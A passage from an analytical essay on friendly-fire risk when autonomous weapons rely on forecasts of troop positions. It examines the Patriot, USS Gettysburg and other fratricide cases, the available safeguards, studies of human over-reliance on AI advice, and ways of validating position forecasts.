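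The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot software identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

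The software used movement as evidence of identity. An aircraft coming in to land and a missile diving at a radar can look alike until their paths diverge. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had only about a minute to decide, and against a real missile the delay could have killed them. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little training on false alarms.

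The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. The aircraft's crew thought the IFF was working, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without one. The battery could also have used an unencrypted mode common to all coalition aircraft, but it did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. This may be why it lacked the codes, and it left the battery's crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

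One hidden fault weakened all three safeguards: the software that identified the target, the IFF and the human operator. Scharre describes the loss as the failure of three independent systems, but the software and the crew both depended on the IFF. The software treated the missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, and the crew then relied on both that classification and the same missing reply. According to the Ministry of Defence, a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the attack.

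U.S. Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among the factors that contributed to the shootdown. An autonomous weapon that followed the same rules perfectly, with the same data, would also have fired.

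A day later, another Patriot radar locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16. The pilot thought the battery was hostile and fired at it, destroying the radar but killing nobody.

### The U.S. Navy F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April 2003, near Karbala in central Iraq, a Patriot missile hit one of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot crews had believed they were facing an Iraqi ballistic missile, but there was none. Accounts differ on what caused the false track and who decided to fire.

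According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the Navy jet for a missile and told the air-defence command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided the supposed missile was heading for it and the unit it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how trained operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile.

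In Scharre's version, the missile track was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference, which the Army may have caused by setting up its radars in a non-standard arrangement. After the Tornado was lost, the Army had kept its batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. When the false track appeared, an operator switched his battery to "ready" so that it could respond. He either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic-fire mode, and it fired as soon as it was ready. Army investigators could not establish why the interceptor then hit the F/A-18, though its own seeker may have found the jet nearby.

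Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a third version, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report. In that version, the software recommended firing and the operator approved without checking the information himself.

What this case shows about autonomous weapons depends on which account is right. If Scharre is right, nobody intended to fire at that moment, and the shootdown is the closest of these cases to a mistake by an autonomous weapon. If Central Command is right, several people looked at the data and agreed on the wrong answer. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq and warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such failures.

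Agreement between two batteries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same interference can affect both radars in the same way. If it does, the second report adds no evidence to the first.

The Army already knew that the Patriot could falsely detect missiles. In January 1991, batteries reacted to false targets two days before the first real missile attack on their area, according to a U.S. Department of Defense account of the Gulf War. Signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars had caused the false targets. The batteries were then set to fire automatically, and the Army later gave operators the decision to fire. Engineers changed the software and put makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars, which solved that particular problem.

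False missiles appeared on Patriot screens again in 2003. An article from The Register, reposted by the AI Incident Database, quotes a CBS reporter who was in a Patriot command post when a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot. The reporter said that some of the missiles on the screens were friendly aircraft and that others didn't exist.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

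The Patriot's designers expected heavy missile attacks, in which crews would have no time to examine each target. But in 30 days of the 2003 war, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1 and judged that the system's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited these conditions poorly. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents.

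The ratio matters for the same reason as the share of friendly vehicles in the earlier classifier example. If the software mistook the aircraft for a missile on one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would misidentify about four friendly aircraft in the month, alongside nine real missiles. Almost a third of the objects it classified as missiles would be friendly aircraft.

The Patriot's friendly-fire record in Iraq looks very bad or very good depending on the denominator. Two of its 11 engagements (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But those two losses came in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The board thought batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation lower than one in 500,000. A commander needs the rate per sortie or per observation to decide whether to switch the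 system on, but the 18 percent to decide whether to believe a particular warning.

The board also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were a long way from being able to share their data and match their tracks, and a battery could be "very much alone". Officers tended to assume that the systems already did both.

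The Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, according to Brookings. Crews still normally engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode, which is sensible because missiles leave little time to respond. The stricter rule would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, because it protects an aircraft only if the software has classified it correctly. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and it had reported a ballistic missile on the day it shot down the F/A-18.

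### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, local time, and fired at another about a minute later. The cruiser was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman against the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that was attacking ships with missiles and drones. The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many conclusions blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times give the most detailed accounts.

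The cruiser's crew had good reason to expect missiles. The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis responded sooner than the Americans had expected. The carrier's strike group had already shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, and there were reports of more drones in the air.

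Two contacts then approached, both marked as unknown on the ship's displays. The crew mistook one for an anti-ship cruise missile. It was a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets and was descending to land on the carrier. The jet behind it, which had just taken fuel from it, was also coming in to land.

#### Why the jets appeared as unknown

Several systems should have marked the jets as friendly. An IFF reply would have identified them. The jets could also identify themselves over Link 16, a data link that military aircraft and ships use to exchange positions and identities, much as Army vehicles use Blue Force Tracking. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks, and software can attach an identity to those tracks.

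Sailors told investigators that the IFF system sometimes displayed old returns, failed to display replies in its newest encrypted mode, or failed to match its returns to the shared CEC tracks. Each fault can keep a crew from recognising a friendly aircraft in a different way. A jet at 300 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so a return that is ten seconds old appears well behind the aircraft that sent it. If software does not match a return to a shared track, the crew can still see an unknown contact even when the ship has an accurate track of the jet and a correct reply from it. A better radar or a more accurate prediction of the jet's position would not necessarily fix this.

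Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. On the night of the shootdown it failed for about three hours but came back more than two hours before the ship fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the shootdown. The investigators also listed a problem with the messages in which Link 16 users report their own position and identity. Published accounts do not say exactly what was wrong with those messages.

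Other sensors were little help. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Without knowing how long the breakdowns lasted, we can't tell how often a friendly jet would have gone unmarked.

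#### What the crew believed

Faulty equipment is less dangerous when its users know about the fault. The sailors on duty in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew fights, did not know that the IFF was failing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had just relieved another shift as the jets were returning.

This changed what an unknown contact meant. A missing friendly mark is good evidence that a contact isn't friendly only if the equipment marks most friendly units. The same condition applies to treating an empty area on a Blue Force Tracking map as clear of friendly units. An unknown contact looks the same on the screen whether or not the condition is met.

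Observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Anyone certain of that has no reason to consider that an unknown contact might be friendly, however unreliable the IFF is. This mistake makes the case the closest of the shootdowns to a failed forecast of friendly positions.

The carrier's air-defence plan also lacked full approval and had not reached every unit. When the Houthis attacked early that night, commanders reassigned jets from the strike to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to object. Some radio messages from returning aircraft went unanswered. An up-to-date count of the jets still in the air might have corrected the crew's belief, but the units had no agreed plan to base one on.

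The cruiser also had little practice with the rest of the group. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea a few days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen.

#### The missiles and the missing order

The crew of the returning tanker saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers later pulled them from the water. The crew in the jet behind saw the explosion, then a missile coming at them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and nearly ejected too, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

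Other people had information that could have stopped the attack. At about the time of the launches, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks on what others had labelled a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to TWZ, there were calls to cease fire, but people ignored or did not hear them.

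This complicates Scharre's argument that a person can limit the damage by refusing to approve the next shot. The same people fired at a second friendly jet within about a minute because nothing had yet changed their minds. The argument still partly holds, since they stopped before firing at the third jet. But a human operator can limit the damage only after learning of the mistake, and by then the ship had already fired two missiles.

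Published accounts attribute the decision to fire to the captain and do not establish what, if anything, the Aegis software recommended. The investigators concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover. But the investigators found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown, and the vice admiral in charge of the fleet wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk.

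U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training and cohesion across the group, and to sailors on the cruiser who did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The summary does not mention the faulty equipment, which is odd because Navy officials told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown.

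The officials also said that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, which gives some support to Scharre's warning about faults that every copy of a weapon shares. Yet more than 30 U.S. warships had taken part in the fighting, and the fault did not lead to a series of shootdowns. On the Gettysburg, it coincided with a new shift, a changed plan and a false belief that everyone had landed. Other crews may have known about the fault or had better information about their own aircraft. Identical autonomous weapons on those ships would have differed less than the crews did, so they would have had less protection from a shared fault.

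### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. U.S. Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while press reports attributed them to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. A missile battery might have acted on a bad track, as the Patriots did, but a fighter pilot could have relied on his own radar, instructions from a controller or what he saw from the cockpit. There is no basis for blaming automation without published findings on what the shooter's equipment showed.

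### Applying the cases to predicted positions

All three aircraft in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases were on their way home. Friendly aircraft returning from a mission often approach from the enemy's direction and fly towards the places that air-defence crews are protecting. A weapon that treats movement from enemy territory as a sign of an enemy could similarly mistake a patrol coming back through its own lines, or a company retreating earlier than planned, for an enemy. It could be a coincidence that all three aircraft were returning. If outbound and returning aircraft were equally at risk, this would happen one time in eight.

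The cases are better evidence about wrong identities than about wrong positions. The Tornado and the Super Hornet were very close to where the radars placed them, or the missiles would probably have missed. A forecast for a platoon that has been silent for half an hour can easily be wrong about both identity and position. The false belief that every jet had landed is more relevant to predicted positions, because it was a mistaken estimate of where friendly forces were. A weapon programmed to treat a road as empty of friendly forces would start with the same mistake if any were on it.

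Time pressure is less of a problem for weapons that hunt ground vehicles. A subsonic cruise missile travels roughly 15 kilometres in a minute, but a column of trucks at 20 kilometres an hour travels only 333 metres. A weapon hunting trucks can therefore often wait for another look or another message, and the Patriot crew's excuse of having little time would not apply. The weapon's designers can still create a deadline by giving it little fuel and programming it to attack before the fuel runs out.

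We also cannot calculate from these cases how often a learned movement forecast would fail. The Patriot classified the Tornado by criteria that its programmers had set, and the Gettysburg's software failed to match identities to tracks, so neither failure came from a learned forecast. Even the older systems' failure rate is unknown from these cases, because investigators study shootdowns and would also need to know how many false tracks appeared when nobody fired.

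People decided to fire at the Tornado and the Super Hornet, and perhaps at the F/A-18 in 2003. An autonomous weapon might have done better in the Red Sea if its designers had forbidden it to attack unknown contacts. But that restriction would not have protected the jet once software had labelled it a cruise missile, and a weapon without a radio link could not have received the call to stop shooting.

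## Safeguards between the forecast and the attack

An army can put several safeguards between a wrong forecast and an attack on its own troops. A useful test is whether they would protect the hypothetical platoon, which drove faster than the planners expected and entered the weapon's search area.

### Expiry times for position data

The simplest safeguard is an expiry time, after which nobody may use a position report to plan an attack. A 15-minute limit would have saved the platoon, because its report was 30 minutes old when the attack began. The planners would have had to radio for a new report or cancel the attack.

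The limit has to apply to the report's age at the moment of attack. A report that is four minutes old at launch satisfies a five-minute limit, but after a ten-minute flight it is 14 minutes old. Short limits rule out many attacks. The planners left a margin of one kilometre, which a vehicle at 40 kilometres an hour covers in 90 seconds. A weapon ten minutes away could not meet a 90-second limit unless it received new reports in flight.

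An expiry time does not filter out a recent report that is wrong, such as the coordinate that the controller near Kandahar read out, or an old report that a clock error has made look new. It can also increase the risk to friendly forces if software deletes expired icons, because a platoon that loses its radio then disappears from the map and the ground around it looks safer to attack. An attack should not rely on an expired report of an enemy, but expired reports of friendly forces should stay on the map as a warning.

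### No-fire areas that grow with data age

A no-fire area is a zone around friendly troops that a weapon may not attack. If its margin grows with data age, an old report blocks more ground instead of disappearing. A cautious formula is

radius = danger radius + position error + maximum speed × data age

Suppose the danger radius is 500 metres, the position error is negligible and the vehicles can travel at 40 kilometres an hour. The exclusion radius is then 1.2 kilometres after one minute of silence, 7.2 after ten and 20.5 after thirty. This rule would have protected the platoon, and it works whether vehicles halt, turn or drive across fields. But after half an hour, a single silent platoon blocks attacks across about 1,300 square kilometres, so a few such platoons could stop all attacks along a front.

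Planners can block less ground by relying on the forecast's stated spread. For the column in the earlier example, a circle with a 90 percent chance of containing it after ten minutes has a radius of 2.2 kilometres, and the blocked area extends beyond that by the danger radius. With 20 such columns and independent errors, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is outside its circle. Raising the chance of containment to 99.9 percent per column increases the circle's radius to 3.9 kilometres.

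A column that turned right at a junction would be 4.7 kilometres from its predicted position, outside even the wider circle. At 20 kilometres an hour, though, it can't be more than 3.3 kilometres from its last reported position, whichever way it went, so a circle of the same size centred there would contain it. The last reported position can therefore be a better centre than the forecast for a circle meant to protect friendly forces. A margin based on the forecast's stated spread is safe only if the forecast is calibrated.

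Neither method protects troops who never reported their position, because there is nothing to draw a circle around. A weapon without a radio link can't receive new no-fire areas after launch. The areas it carries must be large enough at launch to still cover friendly troops who move before the last minute of its search, or the weapon must enlarge them over time using its own clock.

### What an IFF reply shows

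An IFF reply comes from the vehicle itself when it is interrogated, so it can protect a unit even if everyone else has its position wrong. A reply could have saved the platoon if its vehicles had transponders and the weapon could interrogate them.

Silence is much less informative than a reply. Suppose an area contains 10 friendly, 40 enemy and 50 civilian vehicles, and 9 of the friendly ones reply to an IFF query. Of the 91 silent vehicles, 40 are enemy, or 44 percent. The enemy share was 40 percent before the query, so even a very good IFF system adds almost nothing to the case for attacking a silent vehicle. The system is still useful, because only about 1 percent of the silent vehicles are friendly, compared with 10 percent of all the vehicles.

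The Office of Technology Assessment described a way to use IFF without treating a failure to reply as hostile. The coded question separates friends from unknowns, and other evidence, such as the type of vehicle, then identifies the enemies among the unknowns. This second step has become harder since the Cold War because allies and enemies may own the same equipment.

A friend may fail to reply because its transponder is broken, as the Tornado's was, or because it has none. The shooter's equipment can also lose a valid reply, as happened at times on the USS Gettysburg. The agency warned that identification technology too secret to share with allies would be of limited use in a coalition. In 1993, developers were only starting to build question-and-answer devices for land vehicles, half a century after aircraft got them. Spending on better radios and navigation also helps an army fight, while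 IFF does little except prevent friendly fire.

A transponder's reply is a radio transmission, so it may reveal the friendly unit to an enemy who detects it. Transponders that answer only a valid coded question reduce this risk but don't remove it. Troops hiding close to the enemy therefore have a reason to stay silent, and friendly weapons are likely to be searching for targets there.

### A sensor that does not depend on the forecast

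A camera on the weapon can show that a forecast is wrong because it records what is there now, as the American gunner's thermal sight did in the Gulf War. The hypothetical weapon also had an independent camera, but its software could not distinguish friendly armoured vehicles from enemy ones.

Software can destroy that independence by letting a very confident forecast outweigh a correct identification, as in the earlier classifier example. To prevent this, designers can require that the camera's evidence alone be enough to justify an attack. The weapon will then attack fewer of the enemies it encounters, and it may have to fly closer or wait for smoke to clear.

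### Limits on area and flight time

Limits on a weapon's search area and flight time reduce the number of friendly units that an error can endanger, but they don't detect the error. During a five-minute search, a column moving at 20 kilometres an hour can reach the area from up to 1.7 kilometres away, or from up to 50 kilometres away if the weapon searches for as long as Harpy does. But a shorter search would not have helped the platoon, which was in the area from the start.

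When a weapon must stay close to the last sighting, the target has often left the area it can search. An enemy column last seen ten minutes ago moving at 20 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within 3.3 kilometres of the sighting. If every point in that circle is equally likely, a weapon that must stay within one kilometre of the sighting has only a 9 percent chance of having the column in its area. An army might respond by sending more weapons, which would bring back some of the risk to friendly forces.

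Unlike a time limit, which needs only a working clock, an area limit depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is wrong by a kilometre, the weapon can attack outside its permitted area while its software calculates that it is inside.

### Aborting the attack

An order to abort when friendly forces appear helps only if someone detects them and the message arrives in time. The Army allows up to eight seconds to deliver position reports between moving vehicles, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 220 metres in that time. A message that takes that long arrives too late if it is sent in the last few seconds of an attack.

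A stricter rule requires the weapon to receive regular permission to continue and to abort whenever it loses contact. This would prevent many attacks in a war like Ukraine's, where soldiers use last-mile autonomy because jamming cuts the link. Planners could apply the rule only near friendly troops, but they would then need the forecast to know where those troops are.

An operator may have a perfect link to the weapon but have heard nothing from the platoon for half an hour. An abort rule that stops the attack only when the link to the weapon is lost would let it go ahead in that case.

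### Why safeguards fail together

Safeguards can share errors, just as forecasts can. Two checks that each miss 1 dangerous attack in 100 together miss 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently, but still 1 in 100 if they always fail together. If even a tenth of each check's misses come from one fault that affects both, the pair misses about 1 in 925. Adding a third check with the same weakness lowers the rate only to about 1 in 1,000, while planners who assumed independence would expect 1 in a million.

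Several of these safeguards may use the same position reports. A platoon that is not on the network has no report that can expire. It also lacks a no-fire area and an icon on the approving officer's map, and nobody sends the weapon a warning about it. An attack near it therefore looks safer than one near a platoon that reports every minute. A clock error that makes old reports look recent also weakens more than one safeguard, because the reports pass the expiry check and the no-fire areas stay too small.

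IFF and the weapon's camera rely on information other than the map, so adding either to a map-based check is better than adding a second map-based check. But they can share faults with the network. For example, a vehicle that loses electrical power stops sending position reports and answering IFF.

### Human approval

An officer who approves an attack can add an independent check, for example by radioing the platoon. His approval adds very little if he only looks at a screen that shows the platoon where the planners expected it to be. Experiments suggest that people often accept wrong advice from a machine, though the rates vary widely.

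*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone campaign with 135 participants. Each participant saw eight images for less than a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol one of them had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications, and accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent.

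Participants were not told that the robot's advice was random or whether any answer was right. They had some reason to defer to the robot, since they knew their own memory was unreliable, but they had no evidence that the robot was more reliable. The task was not meant to imitate how a military identifies targets.

Over-reliance was much lower in an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

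In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, adjusted for differences such as practice scores. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made little difference to how often civilians switched.

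Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it, because they surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. They also report that about 45 percent of trials in both groups showed "algorithm aversion", meaning that participants did not follow correct advice. Judging from the trial counts, this figure seems to include trials in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice, so it probably overstates distrust by a large margin.

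The gap between 8 and 58 percent probably has a lot to do with what participants could check. The cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, while the people in the drone simulation had only their memory. An officer who approves an attack on vehicles beyond the horizon is closer to the position of the people in the drone simulation. The West Point experiment measured only mistakes that people made by following bad advice. It could not measure mistakes of omission, such as when an officer approves an attack because no friendly icon appears on the map.

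Adding approvers helps less if they all see the same wrong advice. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people picked out targets from a virtual drone while an AI coloured the sight red or blue. When an instant cue was wrong, individuals were 50.2 percent accurate and simulated teams of eight were 74 percent accurate. When a delayed cue was wrong, accuracy was 61.1 percent for individuals and 100 percent for teams of eight.

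Baker and colleagues conclude that the instant cue led people into the same errors, while the delay let them look for themselves first. That is plausible, but the slower AI was also more accurate, so timing may not be the whole explanation. Forming a view first is evidently not enough, because participants in the robot experiment did that too.

Professionals may be less prone than volunteers to over-rely on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and where similar studies did find over-reliance, it was much weaker. However, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were also professionals doing their own job, and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

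An officer who has planned with a faulty forecast for months may also have learned its mistakes, which might make the officer's judgment less independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment, unrelated to weapons, in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

### When predictions help people

Machine predictions can also improve a team's decisions. In *Providing Predictions of Adversary Movements in a Gridworld Environment*, Coady, Dysart and colleagues (2023) tested this with a game on an 11-by-11 grid, in which players try to reach a target before an adversary catches them. A neural network predicted the adversary's next step correctly 83 to 93 percent of the time in single-player tests. Its predictions raised the success rate of computer players from 73.5 to 89.4 percent, and that of human-computer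 pairs from 84.1 to 95.0 percent. People playing alone succeeded about 97 percent of the time with or without the predictions.

Only four people took part, and the gain may not be entirely due to prediction. Without the predictions, the computer player had no information about the adversary, so it may have benefited just from learning where the adversary was. The humans could see the grid and apparently worked out the next move for themselves. The network also had to predict only one step ahead, with the adversary in view.

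Players in the game used the predictions to avoid something, a use in which errors do relatively little harm. Similarly, when planners use a forecast to expand a no-fire area, an error mostly means they miss a chance to attack. Using the same forecast to declare an area clear of friendly forces is more dangerous, because an error can lead to an attack that kills a platoon.

### Speed and the time to check

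Armies have good reasons to want fast decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, a U.S. Army corps using Maven, an AI targeting system, needed 20 people to match an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Some threats leave even less time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that a planned space-based interceptor might have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

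Speed can also make a forecast safer to use, because units have less time to move between the sighting and the attack. Every check adds to that time, but a two-minute radio call also provides an updated position for the friendly platoon, which reduces the risk far more than the two-minute delay increases it. The best places to save time are in passing messages and launching the weapon.

Critics doubt that armies will leave time for the checks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights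 Watch and three research institutions. The hearing was about human rights and the protection of civilians, not friendly fire, but an officer who lacks time to check for civilians also lacks time to check for friendly forces. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) had already warned that people may not examine a machine's output critically enough, while accepting that speed and scale could bring military and humanitarian benefits.

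Lawmakers from both parties share the campaigners' worry. At the May hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on autonomy "was not designed to contemplate". Michael agreed that the directive needed updating, partly because of the threat from adversaries. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that, a week after the September hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty operations.

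However, more checking does not always make troops safer. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that very strict rules could weaken an army so much that the additional deaths from enemy fire would outnumber the lives the rules saved. If safeguards cut friendly-fire deaths from 10 to 2 but raised deaths from enemy fire from 40 to 55, the army would lose seven more soldiers overall. But the agency found that in many of the Gulf War incidents, the shooter was in no immediate danger and could have taken more time.

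## Measuring whether a movement forecast can be trusted

Several of these safeguards work only if an army knows how wrong its forecasts are likely to be. Developers can find out by comparing past forecasts with the units' actual positions, known as ground truth. They also have to decide how small the errors must be, and check for dangerous cases even when the average error is small.

### Two definitions of validation

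Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, gave two definitions of validation for software that combines battlefield reports into an estimate of where the enemy is. The absolute definition sets a limit on the error:

P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

The forecast's error is |S − S′|, the difference between the true situation S and the software's estimate S′. The software passes if the probability that this error is below δ, the largest acceptable error, is at least θ. If an army needs errors under 500 metres in 99 percent of cases, software that achieves this in 97 percent fails.

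The comparative definition replaces the limit with the error of an accepted standard, such as a staff of experienced officers, whose estimate is S″:

P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

Now θ is the lowest acceptable probability that the software's error is smaller than the staff's.

Kott and Milks prefer the comparative definition because a forecast's error depends on the enemy and the observers as well as the software. The enemy hides units and fakes others, and scouts and sensors miss things, before any report reaches the computer. The same program might be wrong by 50 metres against a careless enemy in open country and by 500 metres against a skilled one in a city. An absolute result therefore holds only for the observers and the enemy in that test. If a staff makes its own forecasts from the same reports, bad reports make both sets of forecasts worse, so the difference between their errors is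 a better measure of the software.

This is a good way to grade software, but it has a weakness even for that purpose. Kott and Milks argue that the difference in error stays roughly constant from one deceiver to another, assuming that the software and the staff never give very different estimates. A trick that fools the software but not the staff violates that assumption, and this is the kind of trick an army would most want to discover.

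Software can predict positions more accurately than a staff and still not be accurate enough for a weapon to act on. Suppose the staff always misplaces a friendly company by 2 kilometres and the software always misplaces it by one. The software gets a perfect score on the comparative test, but a weapon that attacks one kilometre from the company's estimated position could hit the company. The test also ignores how much less accurate the software is when the staff does better, because it counts only how often the software is more accurate. If θ were 90 percent, a program that is 20 metres better than the staff in 95 cases out of 100 and 5 kilometres worse in the other five would pass.

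The whole error in an estimate endangers troops near the target, no matter who caused it, so an army needs to run the absolute test before it lets a weapon act on estimates. Kott and Milks's objection is a reason to repeat that test with poor sensors and against skilled deceivers, and to state which conditions each result covers.

### RAID against a hidden enemy

The same results can look very different under the absolute and comparative tests, as in DARPA's later RAID wargames. In Phase I, Ownby and Kott had given both sides complete information about every unit. In the later games, which Kott and Milks describe, the enemy could hide. The friendly side learned the positions of about 20 percent of the enemy force at the start. After that, it learned only what its soldiers and sensors could plausibly have noticed, such as fighters on a roof 400 metres away or machine-gun fire from a window.

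The forces were typically the same size as in Phase I. Either RAID or a staff of four again estimated the enemy's positions for the commander, and the simulator logged every unit's true position.

The researchers scored an estimate by drawing a circle around each estimated enemy position and enlarging all the circles together until they contained half of the actual enemy positions. The radius at that point was the error. They chose this measure partly because officers already knew a similar one for weapon accuracy and found the standard mathematical alternatives hard to interpret.

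By this measure RAID did much better than the staff. Sixty percent of its estimates had an error of 76 metres or less, compared with 115 metres or less for the staff. RAID's error was 50 metres or less in 33.9 percent of its estimates, and the staff's was in 9.6 percent. Both could see little of the enemy at the start of a game, and both improved as it went on.

But the measure covers only the half of the enemy positions that are closest to an estimate. If ten enemy teams are within 50 metres of an estimated position and the other ten are 800 metres from the nearest one, the score is still at most 50 metres. Kott and Milks acknowledge that requiring the circles to contain 60 percent of the enemy instead of 50 could significantly change the conclusions.

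The measure also doesn't penalize false enemy positions. If the software wrongly places an enemy team in a building full of friendly soldiers, the extra circle can improve the score but never worsen it. This is a serious flaw when judging the risk of fratricide, because a false enemy position on top of friendly troops is one of the worst errors an estimate can contain.

The comparison with the staff was not exact either. The comparative definition requires two estimates of the same situation, but RAID and the staff worked on different games, which the organisers had divided at random into two roughly comparable groups. The staff also recorded new estimates only about every 15 minutes, while RAID logged a position every minute. If the scoring used staff estimates between updates, part of the staff's error arose because those estimates were out of date, since a team walking at 4 kilometres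 an hour covers a kilometre in 15 minutes.

These results concern where enemy units were at the time, not where they would be later. Phase I tested forecasts, but with every unit in view. So neither set of results shows how well RAID could forecast the movements of units it couldn't see, and a weapon with a ten-minute flight would need such forecasts.

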